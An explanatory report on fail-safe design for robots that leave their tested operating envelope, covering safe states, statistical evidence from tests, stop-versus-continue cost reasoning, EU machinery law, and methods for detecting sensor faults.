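# Fail-safe design for robots outside their qualified envelope

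## What is a robot's qualified envelope, and what does it mean to fail safely?

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that a breakdown leaves it in a condition that does people little or no harm. Railway signals, lifts and truck air brakes are long-standing examples. Fail-safe design is harder for robots because they move under automatic control, often close to people, and their makers can test only particular machines, in particular places and on particular jobs.

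A robot's qualified envelope is the set of machine configurations, sensor conditions, surroundings, tasks and states of motion for which there is evidence that the robot is safe. A robot outside its envelope may still be safe, but nobody has shown that it is, and this lack of evidence is the usual argument for having it stop.

### How tests and risk assessment set the limits

Engineers find the limits of an envelope by testing and by risk assessment. In a risk assessment, a team lists the robot's tasks, the hazards of each task and the measures that reduce the risk. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's guide for its inspectors, describes both methods for factory robots.

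The machine part of the envelope covers hardware, payload, software, calibration and wear. Payload is the clearest example of how a test leads to a limit. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of lifting machinery to test it with more than its maximum working load. For powered machinery, the load is generally 1.25 times that maximum in the static test and 1.1 times in the dynamic test. If the machine can make several movements at once, testers combine them in the least favourable way during the dynamic test. The manufacturer then marks the machine with its maximum working load, which is lower than either test load. If the permitted load depends on the machine's configuration, a plate must show the load for each configuration.

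Software settings can change without any visible sign, so OSHA suggests that employers monitor the checksums of the safety parameters. A checksum is a short number computed from the settings, and it changes if a setting does. Wear is slower, and OSHA advises repeating measurements periodically to check how well the robot stops and whether the safety distances around it are still right. Two robots of the same model don't automatically share an envelope, since one may carry a different tool or stand beside a walkway instead of a wall. OSHA therefore recommends a separate risk assessment for each installation, even within one plant.

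The envelope covers the condition of the sensors as well as their type, so it assumes they are clean, aligned, working and suited to the place. OSHA advises choosing sensors for the environment they will work in, maintaining them routinely and testing their operation as part of the periodic validation of the whole installation.

A robot's surroundings include floors, light, weather, dust, radio interference and people. A factory robot is formally tested in its surroundings during the site acceptance test. Before the first start-up, the integrator (the company that builds the robot into a workplace) tries the equipment with the site's own power supply, neighbouring machines and environmental conditions, and the user verifies the result.

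Road vehicles have a more developed vocabulary for describing the envelope. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving system, such as kinds of road, weather, time of day and traffic. A robotaxi designed for dry city streets leaves its domain when snow begins to settle. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) uses the term in this sense, following the industry standard SAE J3016. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes another standard, ISO 34503, which sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. It also distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, the conditions in which the vehicle will have to work. If the target is wider than the design, the vehicle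 will eventually leave its domain. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies the idea to farm machinery.

An operational design domain (ODD) is narrower than a qualified envelope because it largely leaves out the robot's own condition, such as worn brakes or a miscalibrated camera. An ODD can also include conditions that a qualified envelope should not, because a system designed for rain may have had few tests in rain.

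Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives a simple example of how a robot's surroundings can change its safe limits. An automated car follows another on a motorway, at a distance its software computes from both cars' speeds, its own response time and the available braking force. When it starts to rain, less braking force is available, so that distance may now be too short even though neither car has changed speed. The paper derives thresholds for the braking capacity the car needs and for the time it may take to become safe again. These thresholds determine whether the car can keep driving or must carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

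The task matters because it determines how the robot moves and what it carries. OSHA points out that a robot's movements are predictable while the workpiece and the environment stay constant, but a change in either can alter them. Even a small arm with a payload of only 3 kg can do very dangerous work if someone gives it the wrong tool.

A robot's state of motion is its speed, direction, posture and the force it is exerting at a given instant. When a programmer teaches a factory robot from within its reach, OSHA limits the robot's speed to 250 mm per second. For robots that may touch people at work, engineers measure the force and pressure of each expected contact and compare them with the permissible values for the part of the body touched.

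These limits depend on one another. A load that is safe close to the robot's body may tip it over at arm's length, which is why load plates list a figure for each configuration. So a robot can stay within each individual limit and still be in a combination that nobody has tried.

### An invented warehouse robot

The running example in this report is an invented 150 kg wheeled warehouse robot with an arm. It moves boxes between shelves and packing tables, and uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to people and obstacles. It is qualified for payloads of up to 10 kg, dry floors and speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. It brakes at 1.5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.2 s.

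| Part of the envelope | What the evidence covers | One way of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Payload up to 10 kg, brakes in the condition tested | A worker hands it a 14 kg crate |
| Sensors | A clean, correctly aligned scanner | A knock tilts the scanner towards the ceiling |
| Surroundings | Dry floors | A leaking pipe wets an aisle |
| Task | Moving boxes between shelves and tables | A supervisor uses it to push a loaded trolley |
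| State of motion | Up to 1.5 m/s | It gathers speed on a loading ramp |

A combination of conditions could also take the robot outside its qualified envelope, even if each is within the limits in the table. For example, its makers may never have tested a tight turn at 1.5 m/s with a full 10 kg at the end of an outstretched arm.

### Three ways out of the envelope

The five parts describe where the limits lie. For a designer who wants the robot to notice that it has crossed one, it is more useful to ask what went wrong, and there are three broad answers:

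- A sensor breaks. The scanner goes blind, freezes on an old reading or reports distances that are wrong.
- The machine is not the one that was tested. It has a heavier tool, a worn brake, new software or a joint that someone has recalibrated badly.
- The surroundings or the task are new. The floor is wet, or the object in the gripper is unlike anything in the tests.

Sensors are part of the machine, but the list separates them because the robot needs them to detect the other two kinds of trouble. The list omits state of motion because a robot usually reaches an untested speed or posture through one of the listed problems, such as an unfamiliar ramp or a worn brake.

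A robot can encounter new surroundings with every part in working order, as the warehouse robot may when it rolls onto the wet aisle. OSHA's guide includes an accident of this kind, in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot moved along its programmed path and struck the worker. OSHA lists three possible causes, none of them a broken part: servicing during automatic operation, insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider locking out the power.

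The car industry makes the same distinction. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but whose specification or technology is inadequate for the situation. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines fail-safe and related terms on the assumption that the specification is sufficient, so its definitions cover only faults. A robot that handles every fault its designers listed can still have an accident on a wet floor.

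### From fault to safe state

A fault is a defect in a part, such as a cracked wire in the scanner's cable. A failure is the loss of a function, which a fault may cause. If the wire breaks, the robot can no longer detect people unless a second scanner covers the same area, in which case it has a fault but no failure.

A safe state is one in which the remaining risk to people is acceptable and which the robot can hold until someone intervenes. For many factory arms, standing still with the brakes locked is a safe state. How much risk is acceptable depends on the industry. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system poses no "unreasonable risk", which allows some risk. The American rules for automatic train-stopping systems, *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems* in the Code of Federal Regulations, are stricter as written. They define a safe state as one that cannot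 cause death or injury when the system fails. Whether a state is safe also depends on the machine's surroundings. For example, a car that pulls over after a fault relies on other drivers to steer around it.

A robot's fallback is the prepared behaviour that takes it from normal operation to a safe state. One example is the Safe Halt system that Ackermann developed for automated vehicles. During normal driving, the main software continually supplies an emergency path and a maximum speed for each point along it. If that software fails, a separate function guides the vehicle along the path to a stop without exceeding those speeds. In the driving standard, a fallback responds to either a failure that affects the driving or an exit from the operational design domain.

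"Minimal risk condition" is the automated driving term for the safe state at the end of the fallback, such as a robotaxi standing on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. The term slightly overstates the definition in SAE J3016, which is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Ackermann stresses that a reduced risk need not be an acceptable one. For example, few people would call a car safe if it had stopped in the fast lane of a motorway, even though it is stable and stopped.

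A machine is fail-safe if its design makes a failure lead to a safe state. For example, a robot arm whose brakes lock when its power fails stops working and holds its position. A machine is fail-operational if its function continues, fully or in part, after a failure. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car steered by two electric motors, with no mechanical link between the driver and the steering. When one motor develops a fault, a safety mechanism removes its torque, and the other motor keeps steering. They call the steering fail-operational only if the remaining motor can deliver full performance, and "fail-degraded" if it can steer safely but with less torque. Other writers use "fail-operational" for both. A degraded mode is reduced operation that engineers have tested for a given fault, such as a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly.

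These labels also depend on whether one is describing a single component or the whole system. In the steering example, the faulty motor is fail-safe because it stops working and goes slack, but the steering as a whole keeps working.

### A fail-safe machine still fails

A fail-safe machine will still fail, but its designers have chosen in advance what the failure leads to. The term can be misread to mean that failure is impossible.

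The railway track circuit is an old and clear example of failing safely. A small current runs along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) and back along the other rail. While current reaches the relay, the signal can show "proceed". When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current an easier path, so the relay loses current and drops, which sets the signal to "stop". A broken rail or a dead power supply has the same effect. In the United States, *Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires nearly all control circuits that affect train safety to follow this closed circuit principle, so that an interruption of the current puts the signal or other equipment into its "most restrictive condition". Likewise, a burnt-out lamp must not make a signal look more permissive than intended.

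Such a signal still fails, like any other equipment. When it does, trains wait at a red light with an empty track ahead of them, passengers miss their connections, and someone has to go out and repair the circuit. The railway accepts these delays and repairs because the opposite failure, a green light with a train ahead, could kill people.

Even this design covers only certain faults. Sand, rust or grease on the rails can keep the wheels from making good electrical contact, and the relay may then stay energised with a train on the track. The American rules do not count this as a violation, but a railroad that knows of such conditions must take adequate measures to protect its trains. Similarly, Stolte and colleagues define "fail-safe" as a description of how a system behaves under a specific combination of faults, and a single combination that the designers have not covered invalidates the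 label for the whole system. Buyers of a fail-safe robot should therefore ask which faults the claim covers.

Many robots have spring-applied brakes, which work on a principle similar to the track circuit's. An electromagnet holds the brake open against a spring, and when the current stops, for whatever reason, the spring closes it. If the warehouse robot had these brakes on its wheels, they would stop it on a dry floor when its battery went flat. On the wet aisle, the brakes would close just as quickly, but the locked wheels could slide.

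## Why is failing safely preferred to acting beyond the tested range?

Engineers usually want a warehouse robot carrying a box to stop when it reaches a wet aisle, even though it might cross without trouble. Stopping makes the box late, and someone has to fetch the robot, but there are four reasons to prefer it. First, the engineers tested the robot only on dry floors. Second, an injury would be much worse than a late box. Third, the software that would decide whether to go on may be as poorly suited to the wet floor as the rest of the robot. Fourth, engineers can check a simple stop more thoroughly than everything the robot might do if it carried on. All four reasons have limits, and sometimes carrying on is the better choice.

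### What a clean test record can support

A robot that injures nobody in n test trips may still have a nonzero chance p of injuring someone on each trip, because a rare event can easily be absent from a short series. If p is the same on every trip and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n.

The statistical rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure probability at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues' *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. For the robot, 300 trips without a failure are compatible with a failure risk of up to 1 in 100 per trip, and 3,000 with up to 1 in 1,000.

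Both assumptions can fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. Three hundred trips in one morning, with one fresh set of brakes, are weaker evidence than 300 trips spread over a year. The failure probability can also change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, treats a major software update or a move to another country as starting a new failure process with its own probabilities.

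If a robot completes a thousand trips on dry concrete without failing, we can put an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate there, but the trips don't let us put any limit on its failure rate on wet concrete.

Learned controllers can perform much worse when conditions change, even if the task stays the same. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six robot policy models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, on the same tasks under different simulated conditions. Average success was 58.26% when the camera view changed and 60.35% when the robot changed. The model that scored best under the original conditions succeeded 40.22% of the time when the camera view changed. Changing the lighting reduced success much less, probably because, unlike a new camera position or robot body, it does not alter the relation between what is in the image and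 where the arm has to go.

A policy that performs well under one set of conditions can do much worse when those conditions change even modestly. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 policies on tasks in which something changed partway through. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 68.2% of cases when nothing changed. When the camera was shifted by a quarter of the amount used in the main test, it succeeded in 51.7% of cases if the shift came mid-task and 36.0% if the view was shifted from the start. These experiments measured unfinished tasks, not injuries, so they don't provide a value for p.

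Old evidence can still be useful after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an autonomous car that has driven through a city's winter without a failure and now faces its summer. In their method, the assessor must state how confident they are that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor in their example is 90% confident, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

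That discount applies when an unchanged vehicle moves from harder conditions to easier ones. The warehouse robot is moving from dry floors to a wet one, which is harder, so the discount would not apply to its record on dry floors.

### Weighing an injury against a late box

The case for stopping also depends on what each choice could cost. Let p be the chance that continuing causes harm, q the chance that stopping causes the same harm, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of the stop, such as lost work and a technician's time. Continuing then has an expected cost of pH, and stopping has an expected cost of C + qH. The robot should stop when

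pH > C + qH.

Suppose H is 1,000,000, C is 50 and stopping is harmless, so q = 0. The break-even value of p is 50 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. If the risk of continuing is any higher, the robot should stop.

By the rule of three, engineers would need about 60,000 failure-free trials to support a claim that p is below 1 in 20,000. At one trial every two minutes, day and night, that would take 83 days. A single injury during the trials would raise the number needed to about 95,000. Tests of learned robot controllers are usually far smaller. In an example from *Physical AI*, a controller succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which supports only the claim that its success rate is at least about 64%.

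For the wet aisle, the number of trials is zero and the rule of three gives no bound.

The result depends heavily on H. The table uses invented costs, keeps C at 50 and q at zero, and changes only the worst likely outcome.

| Worst likely outcome | H | Break-even p | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | About 60,000 |
| Damaged shelf and stock | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | About 600 |
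| A few crushed boxes | 500 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |

The preference for stopping is strong where the robot could hurt people, and much weaker elsewhere. If an aisle is fenced off and only boxes are at risk, a warehouse manager could reasonably let the robot try crossing a wet floor.

### Does an unknown risk count as a high one?

One objection is that not knowing p does not mean that p is high. The wet aisle may be harmless, and the lack of tests is not evidence either way.

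Some of the experiments support this objection. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions lowered one policy's success rate by 16 percentage points, but lowered that of a policy designed for varied cameras by only 0.81. Performance outside the tested range can be anything from poor to perfect. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a real robot with its camera in a position absent from training. The improved controller succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts at a headphone-stand task that needs fine alignment, and in all 30 attempts at a laptop-lid task.

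A statistical version of the objection is that 3/n is an upper limit on p, so a designer who enters it into the decision rule as an estimate will overstate the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of its first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. When they included that knowledge, their estimate of the next patient's risk was 0.022%, about an eightieth of the limit. They advise decision-makers to use everything they know about a probability instead of its worst plausible value.

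This advice reduces the amount of evidence the robot's makers need. If they begin by treating every value of p as equally likely, their average estimate of p after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). That estimate falls to the break-even point after about 20,000 trials instead of 60,000. Winkler and colleagues would consider even that starting point unrealistic for most rare events, because it gives a 50% chance that p is above one half.

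Still, stopping can be right even when p is low. Imagine an engineer who is 99% sure that the wet floor adds no risk, but sees a 1% chance that it raises the risk of an injury to 1 in 100. The engineer's average estimate is 1 in 10,000, twice the break-even value. To justify continuing, the engineer would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the floor is harmless, which is hard without a test or a good physical reason, such as a measurement of the floor's grip.

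### When stopping carries the same risk

The examples so far have assumed that stopping is harmless. Raising q can make continuing preferable to stopping. The next table keeps H at 1,000,000 and C at 50, and sets the risk from continuing at 1 in 1,000, so continuing always has an expected cost of 1,000.

| Chance that stopping causes the harm (q) | Expected cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
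| 0 | 50 | Stop |
| 1 in 2,000 | 550 | Stop |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,050 | Continue |
| 1 in 500 | 2,050 | Continue |

Acting becomes the better choice once q exceeds 0.00095, just below p. Because C is so small beside H, the lost work hardly affects the answer, which depends mainly on which choice is more likely to hurt someone. q may well be higher than p for a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway, or for a warehouse robot that stops across a fire exit during an evacuation.

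Designers therefore have to estimate p and q in the same way. If they use a worst case for the risk of continuing and a best guess for the risk of stopping, the rule will favour stopping too often. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine. A newborn tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positive. Using the upper limit for the false-positive rate, a seemingly cautious choice, gave only a 1.8% chance that the baby was ill, whereas using their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%.

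### Who decides whether to continue?

The decision rule needs values for p and q when the decision is made. If the robot's own software supplies them, that software must rely on sensors and models that may have just left their tested range.

A robot's estimate of its own risk is likely to be least accurate when accuracy matters most. If a knock has tilted the scanner towards the ceiling, it detects no obstacle in the aisle, so the planning software calculates that the way is clear and that p is close to zero. The calculation is correct, but the input is wrong. A learned controller can fail in a similar way. If a camera has moved and the controller misjudges where to put the gripper as a result, another network that uses the same image to estimate the distance to a worker may also be wrong.

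One response is to give the decision to a separate component with a narrower job. Autonomy and Verification's *Operational Monitor*, one entry in a map of safety arguments for robots, calls for "diverse and independent monitors" that keep the robot within its operational envelope by applying fail-safe states. For example, a monitor could detect that the robot is moving or accelerating too fast for its distance from an obstacle. To do this, it compares a speed and a distance with a limit, and doesn't have to predict what would happen if the robot continued.

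The monitor must be independent of the tilted scanner, because if it takes its distances from the scanner, it will repeat the scanner's error. The monitor can also leave its own tested range. This is a particular risk for a learned monitor, since situations that are new to the robot may also be unlike the monitor's training data. The robot can therefore be wrong to stop as well as wrong to continue. But when stopping is harmless, an unnecessary stop costs 50, while a wrong decision to continue may cost 1,000,000.

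A robot can still decide to keep working after a fault if engineers have tested that decision and the degraded mode that follows it, because the robot remains inside its qualified envelope.

### Why a stop is easier to verify

How a robot brakes depends mostly on its speed, its load and the floor. Dividing each of these into ten levels gives 1,000 combinations. If the robot keeps working, the positions of people, the shapes of objects, the lighting and the instruction it received also matter. Eight such conditions at ten levels each give 100 million combinations.

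What the robot did earlier can also affect whether it fails. In *LIBERO-MAX*, three policies produced 84 cases in which the policy succeeded both with the original camera view and when it began with a changed view, but failed when the view changed during the task. Testing only the two fixed views would have missed these failures.

The established standards also suit simple functions better. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, two standards for safety-related control systems, are meant for behaviour that is defined, traceable and repeatable. They were not designed for software whose response to the same situation can vary, and the tools for validating such software are still immature. An engineer can therefore use these standards to support a claim about an emergency stop much more easily than a claim about a neural network that improvises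 a way across a wet floor.

Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, accepts part of this argument. He wants a safety layer beneath the learned software that keeps the robot's behavior predictable even when its perception fails. But he considers fixed safety zones outdated for mobile robots and proposes zones that grow and shrink as the robot and nearby people move. Such zones could prevent many unnecessary stops, though they would also give engineers more software to verify. Sharif has a commercial interest in the change because he founded 3Laws, a robot safety company.

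Stopping is simple only for some robots. A wheeled robot can lock its brakes and stay where it is, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Engineers have also verified the stop only for the conditions in which they tested it. The warehouse robot's good braking record on dry floors is no better as evidence for the wet aisle than its normal driving record. A designer who wants to rely on the brakes there has to test them on wet floors, even though the robot isn't permitted to work on such floors. This is still a much smaller job than testing everything the robot does.

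### People bypass safeguards that get in their way

Another objection to frequent stops is that if a robot keeps stopping for no good reason, the people who work with it may disable whatever is stopping it.

The best figures come from Germany and cover machinery in general. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the country's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) drew on about 1,000 experts and an examination of about 200 machines. According to DGUV, those experts estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines were affected. The two samples differ,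 so the fall from 37% to 27.2% may not be a real improvement, although 57.3% of the later respondents thought the practice had become rarer.

Every unnecessary stop creates another occasion for people to bypass a robot's safeguards, because someone has to clear the fault after an unexpected stop. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, ahead of setup at 52.1% and repair at 51.1%. Inconvenience seems to matter too. 45.4% of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers, which workers generally find less of a hindrance.

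About half of the survey's respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been bypassed. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. EUROGIP, a French organisation that tracks occupational risks in Europe, puts injuries from defeated safeguards in Germany at about 10,000 a year. The survey did not collect injury counts, so that figure needs another source.

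All these percentages are estimates from people who chose to answer, many of whom the insurers reached through trade fairs and social media. The survey also did not measure how often each machine stopped. It shows that bypassing is common and that people do it when safeguards hinder their work, but a designer can't use it to work out how many false alarms a robot's users will put up with.

The decision rule can include this effect in C. Suppose, for illustration, that each unnecessary stop adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that staff will disable the safeguard, and that a disabled safeguard adds a 5% chance of a serious injury before someone restores it. This adds 50 to C, doubling it to 100, and raises the break-even p to 1 in 10,000. The robot should still stop for serious risks but tolerate slightly larger risks than before.

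A better remedy is to reduce unnecessary stops. In the German survey, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, as a way to help prevent bypassing, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management.

### How European law states the principle

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, makes part of this preference a legal duty. The rule in section 1.2.1 of Annex III (consolidated text, EUR-Lex) applies to machines whose behaviour or logic is wholly or partly "self-evolving" and whose makers intend them to work with some degree of independence from people. The control system must not cause such a machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

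This wording doesn't cover the condition of the hardware and sensors, so a robot with a worn brake would not breach this rule while doing its usual job in its usual aisle. Other rules in the section, which apply to all machinery, fill some of the gap. A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

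The Regulation allows alternatives to stopping on the spot. A machine that keeps working safely after a fault can satisfy the rule on hazardous situations. For autonomous mobile machinery, the remote supervisor's controls may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, which allows for cases where the machine has stopped somewhere dangerous. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, Annex III requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible.

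It is less clear which robots fall under the rule on self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of the term and argues that it covers more than many technologists would assume. A robot that keeps learning at work is an obvious case, but one whose maker froze its trained neural network before sale is more debatable. The answer also affects how the maker gets approval, because an outside body must assess machine-learning components with self-evolving behaviour if they perform safety functions, according to a European Parliament summary.

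The Regulation replaces Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, has already amended it but leaves section 1.2.1 unchanged. The amendment removes machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028.

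*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, a commentary in Social Europe, criticises the delay. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act during the transition, but the commentary argues that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. The delay concerns the additional AI requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. The ban on acting beyond the defined task and movement space does not depend on them and still takes effect in January 2027.

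## How does a robot detect a broken sensor in time?

European law requires a robot's protective devices either to work fully or to stop the machine, so the control system must be able to detect a failed sensor. This is much harder when the sensor keeps sending wrong readings that look normal than when it stops sending readings. Engineers catch such faults by checking the readings against physical limits, a clock, other sensors or a prediction. The checks must be fast enough for the robot to stop before the fault hurts someone.

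### How sensors fail

Most sensor faults take one of six forms. Several examples below involve an encoder, a sensor that measures the angle of a joint.

| Fault | What the control software receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | A cable breaks and the laser scanner's messages stop |
| Stuck | The same value again and again | An encoder reports 30° while the joint turns |
| Biased | Values that are wrong by a constant amount | A badly set zero point makes every joint angle 4° too high |
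| Drifting | Values whose error grows slowly | A gyroscope warms up, and the heading it reports shifts by 1° a minute |
| Late | Correct values for an earlier moment | A busy network delays each scan by 0.3 s |
| Intermittent | Good values with gaps or jumps | A loose connector loses contact whenever the robot crosses a bump |

Even a small fault can matter. If the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and its scans arrive 0.3 s late, a person standing in the aisle is 45 cm closer than the latest scan shows.

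The hardest fault to catch is a wrong value that is plausible. A scanner reading that puts a person 900 m away inside a warehouse is obviously false. But if the scanner reports 2.4 m when the person is at 1.9 m, the control system needs information beyond that reading to find the error.

### Checking one sensor by itself

A range limit rejects readings outside the machine's physical range. If a joint can turn only between −170° and +170°, a reading of 400° must be wrong. A rate limit rejects changes faster than the machine can move. A joint with a top speed of 180° a second moves at most 0.18° in a millisecond, so a jump of 5° between two readings a millisecond apart must be wrong.

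A stuck sensor passes both checks. Designers can add a check for readings that change too little, because the last digits of a working sensor's output usually keep changing. A biased or slowly drifting sensor passes this check too.

Engineers call such tests plausibility checks. The control-system standard ISO 13849-1 now defines the term, according to IBF's *Zuordnungstabelle EN ISO 13849-1*, a table comparing the standard's editions.

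A sensor that stops sending data needs a check based on time. A heartbeat is a message that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A watchdog is a timer that stops the robot if the next heartbeat does not arrive in time. Similarly, European machinery law requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically when it no longer receives the correct control signal (Lundteigen, 2026, *Machine Safety*).

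A heartbeat shows that messages are arriving, but their contents may be old. Suppose the scanner freezes and a communications chip keeps resending its last scan. The watchdog still receives a message every few milliseconds, so it does nothing. The scanner itself can add a counter and a timestamp to each scan so that the receiver can detect repeated, missing and late ones. A draft revision of ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) adds a table of transmission errors.

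### Comparing two sensors

A second sensor can reveal a wrong value that looks plausible. Suppose two encoders measure the same joint, and one reports 30° while the other reports 34°. If the designer has set a tolerance of 1°, at least one encoder must be wrong. But the comparison does not show whether the true angle is 30°, 34° or something else.

This is enough for a robot that can safely stand still, because it can stop without working out which encoder failed, but a helicopter in the air needs at least one reading it can rely on.

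The second sensor also makes stops more frequent, because a fault in either one now halts the robot. If each encoder fails once every ten years on average, the pair will stop the robot about once every five years. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report with formulas for two-channel systems, assumes that designers add the second channel for safety, not to keep the machine running. A channel is a chain of parts that can carry out the safety function by itself, usually a sensor, some logic and a device that stops the movement.

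Comparing two sensors reveals little while their signals stay the same. If both watch a doorway that nobody uses, one could be stuck on "clear", and the fault would show only when someone walked through. The guidance in the current edition of ISO 13849-1 takes this into account. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a designer might credit a comparison with finding 99% of dangerous failures only if the signals change at least once a month, and with finding none if they change less than once a year. A designer can avoid the problem with a dynamic test, in which the control system briefly switches the signal and checks that both channels respond.

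### Voting among three sensors

With three sensors, the control system can keep working after one fails. If three encoders read 30.0°, 34.0° and 30.1°, a two-out-of-three vote rejects the 34.0° and uses the other two. A common method is to take the middle value, which here is 30.1°. After that failure, only two good encoders remain, so if they disagree, the robot can stop but can't determine which one is wrong.

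Voting works only if the sensors fail independently. If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at a given moment and faults are independent, the chance that two particular sensors are both wrong is 1 in a million. If 2% of each sensor's faults have a cause that also affects the other, these shared faults alone raise that chance to 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times as high. ISO 13849-1 uses the same 2% in its simplified method for estimating failure rates, and the technical report from ISO allows other values.

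Several sensors can fail from the same cause, which is easy to overlook. Two scanners may share a power supply or a software error, or both may have dust on their windows. A technician may also calibrate both against the same faulty gauge. If two of three sensors are wrong in the same way, they outvote the one that is right, and the robot acts on the false reading as if it were correct.

Designers can reduce this risk by separating the sensors' cables and power supplies, protecting the electronics from voltage surges and using different types of sensors. For example, if a robot measures distance with both a camera and a laser scanner, glare that blinds the camera may not affect the scanner, although thick dust could still blind both.

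### Comparing a sensor with a prediction

A robot can also compare a reading with what a mathematical model predicts. The difference is called the residual:

r = measured value − predicted value.

The control system raises an alarm when the size of the residual r, the sensor reading minus the model's prediction, exceeds a threshold. Suppose a joint is at 30.0° and its motor is turning it at 60° a second. After 10 ms the model predicts an angle of 30.6°. If the encoder is stuck at 30.0°, the residual is −0.6°, and with a threshold of 0.3° the system raises the alarm immediately.

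A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose the encoder is healthy and the residual has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1°. Then 0.27% of readings will exceed the 0.3° threshold by chance. At 100 readings a second, that is a false alarm about every four seconds, which is too often for a robot working in a warehouse. If the control system waits for three such readings in a row, false alarms fall to about one every six days, provided the noise in each reading is independent of the last. Waiting delays detection by two readings, or 20 ms.

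Slow drift can escape a residual check. If each prediction starts from the sensor's previous reading, it already includes the accumulated error, so the residual contains only the tiny error added since then. Engineers can sum the residuals over time, so that small errors in one direction build up while random noise largely cancels out. They can also start the prediction from a different sensor.

Checking a sensor against a model of the robot can reveal faults that comparing identical sensors would miss, because dust can affect identical sensors in the same way without affecting the model. However, the model must describe the robot accurately. If the robot has changed, for example because it is carrying a heavier tool, the residual can be large even though the sensor works.

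### How much do the checks catch?

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023) gives the formula from ISO 13849-1:

DC = λ_DD / λ_D,

where λ_DD is the rate of detected dangerous failures and λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it could stop the safety function from working, as when a scanner reports a clear aisle with a person in it. If the scanner instead reports a person who isn't there, the robot stops unnecessarily, and the failure does not count towards DC.

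Suppose a sensor has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour and its checks detect 90% of them. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is then

10⁻⁶ × (1 − 0.9) = 10⁻⁷ an hour.

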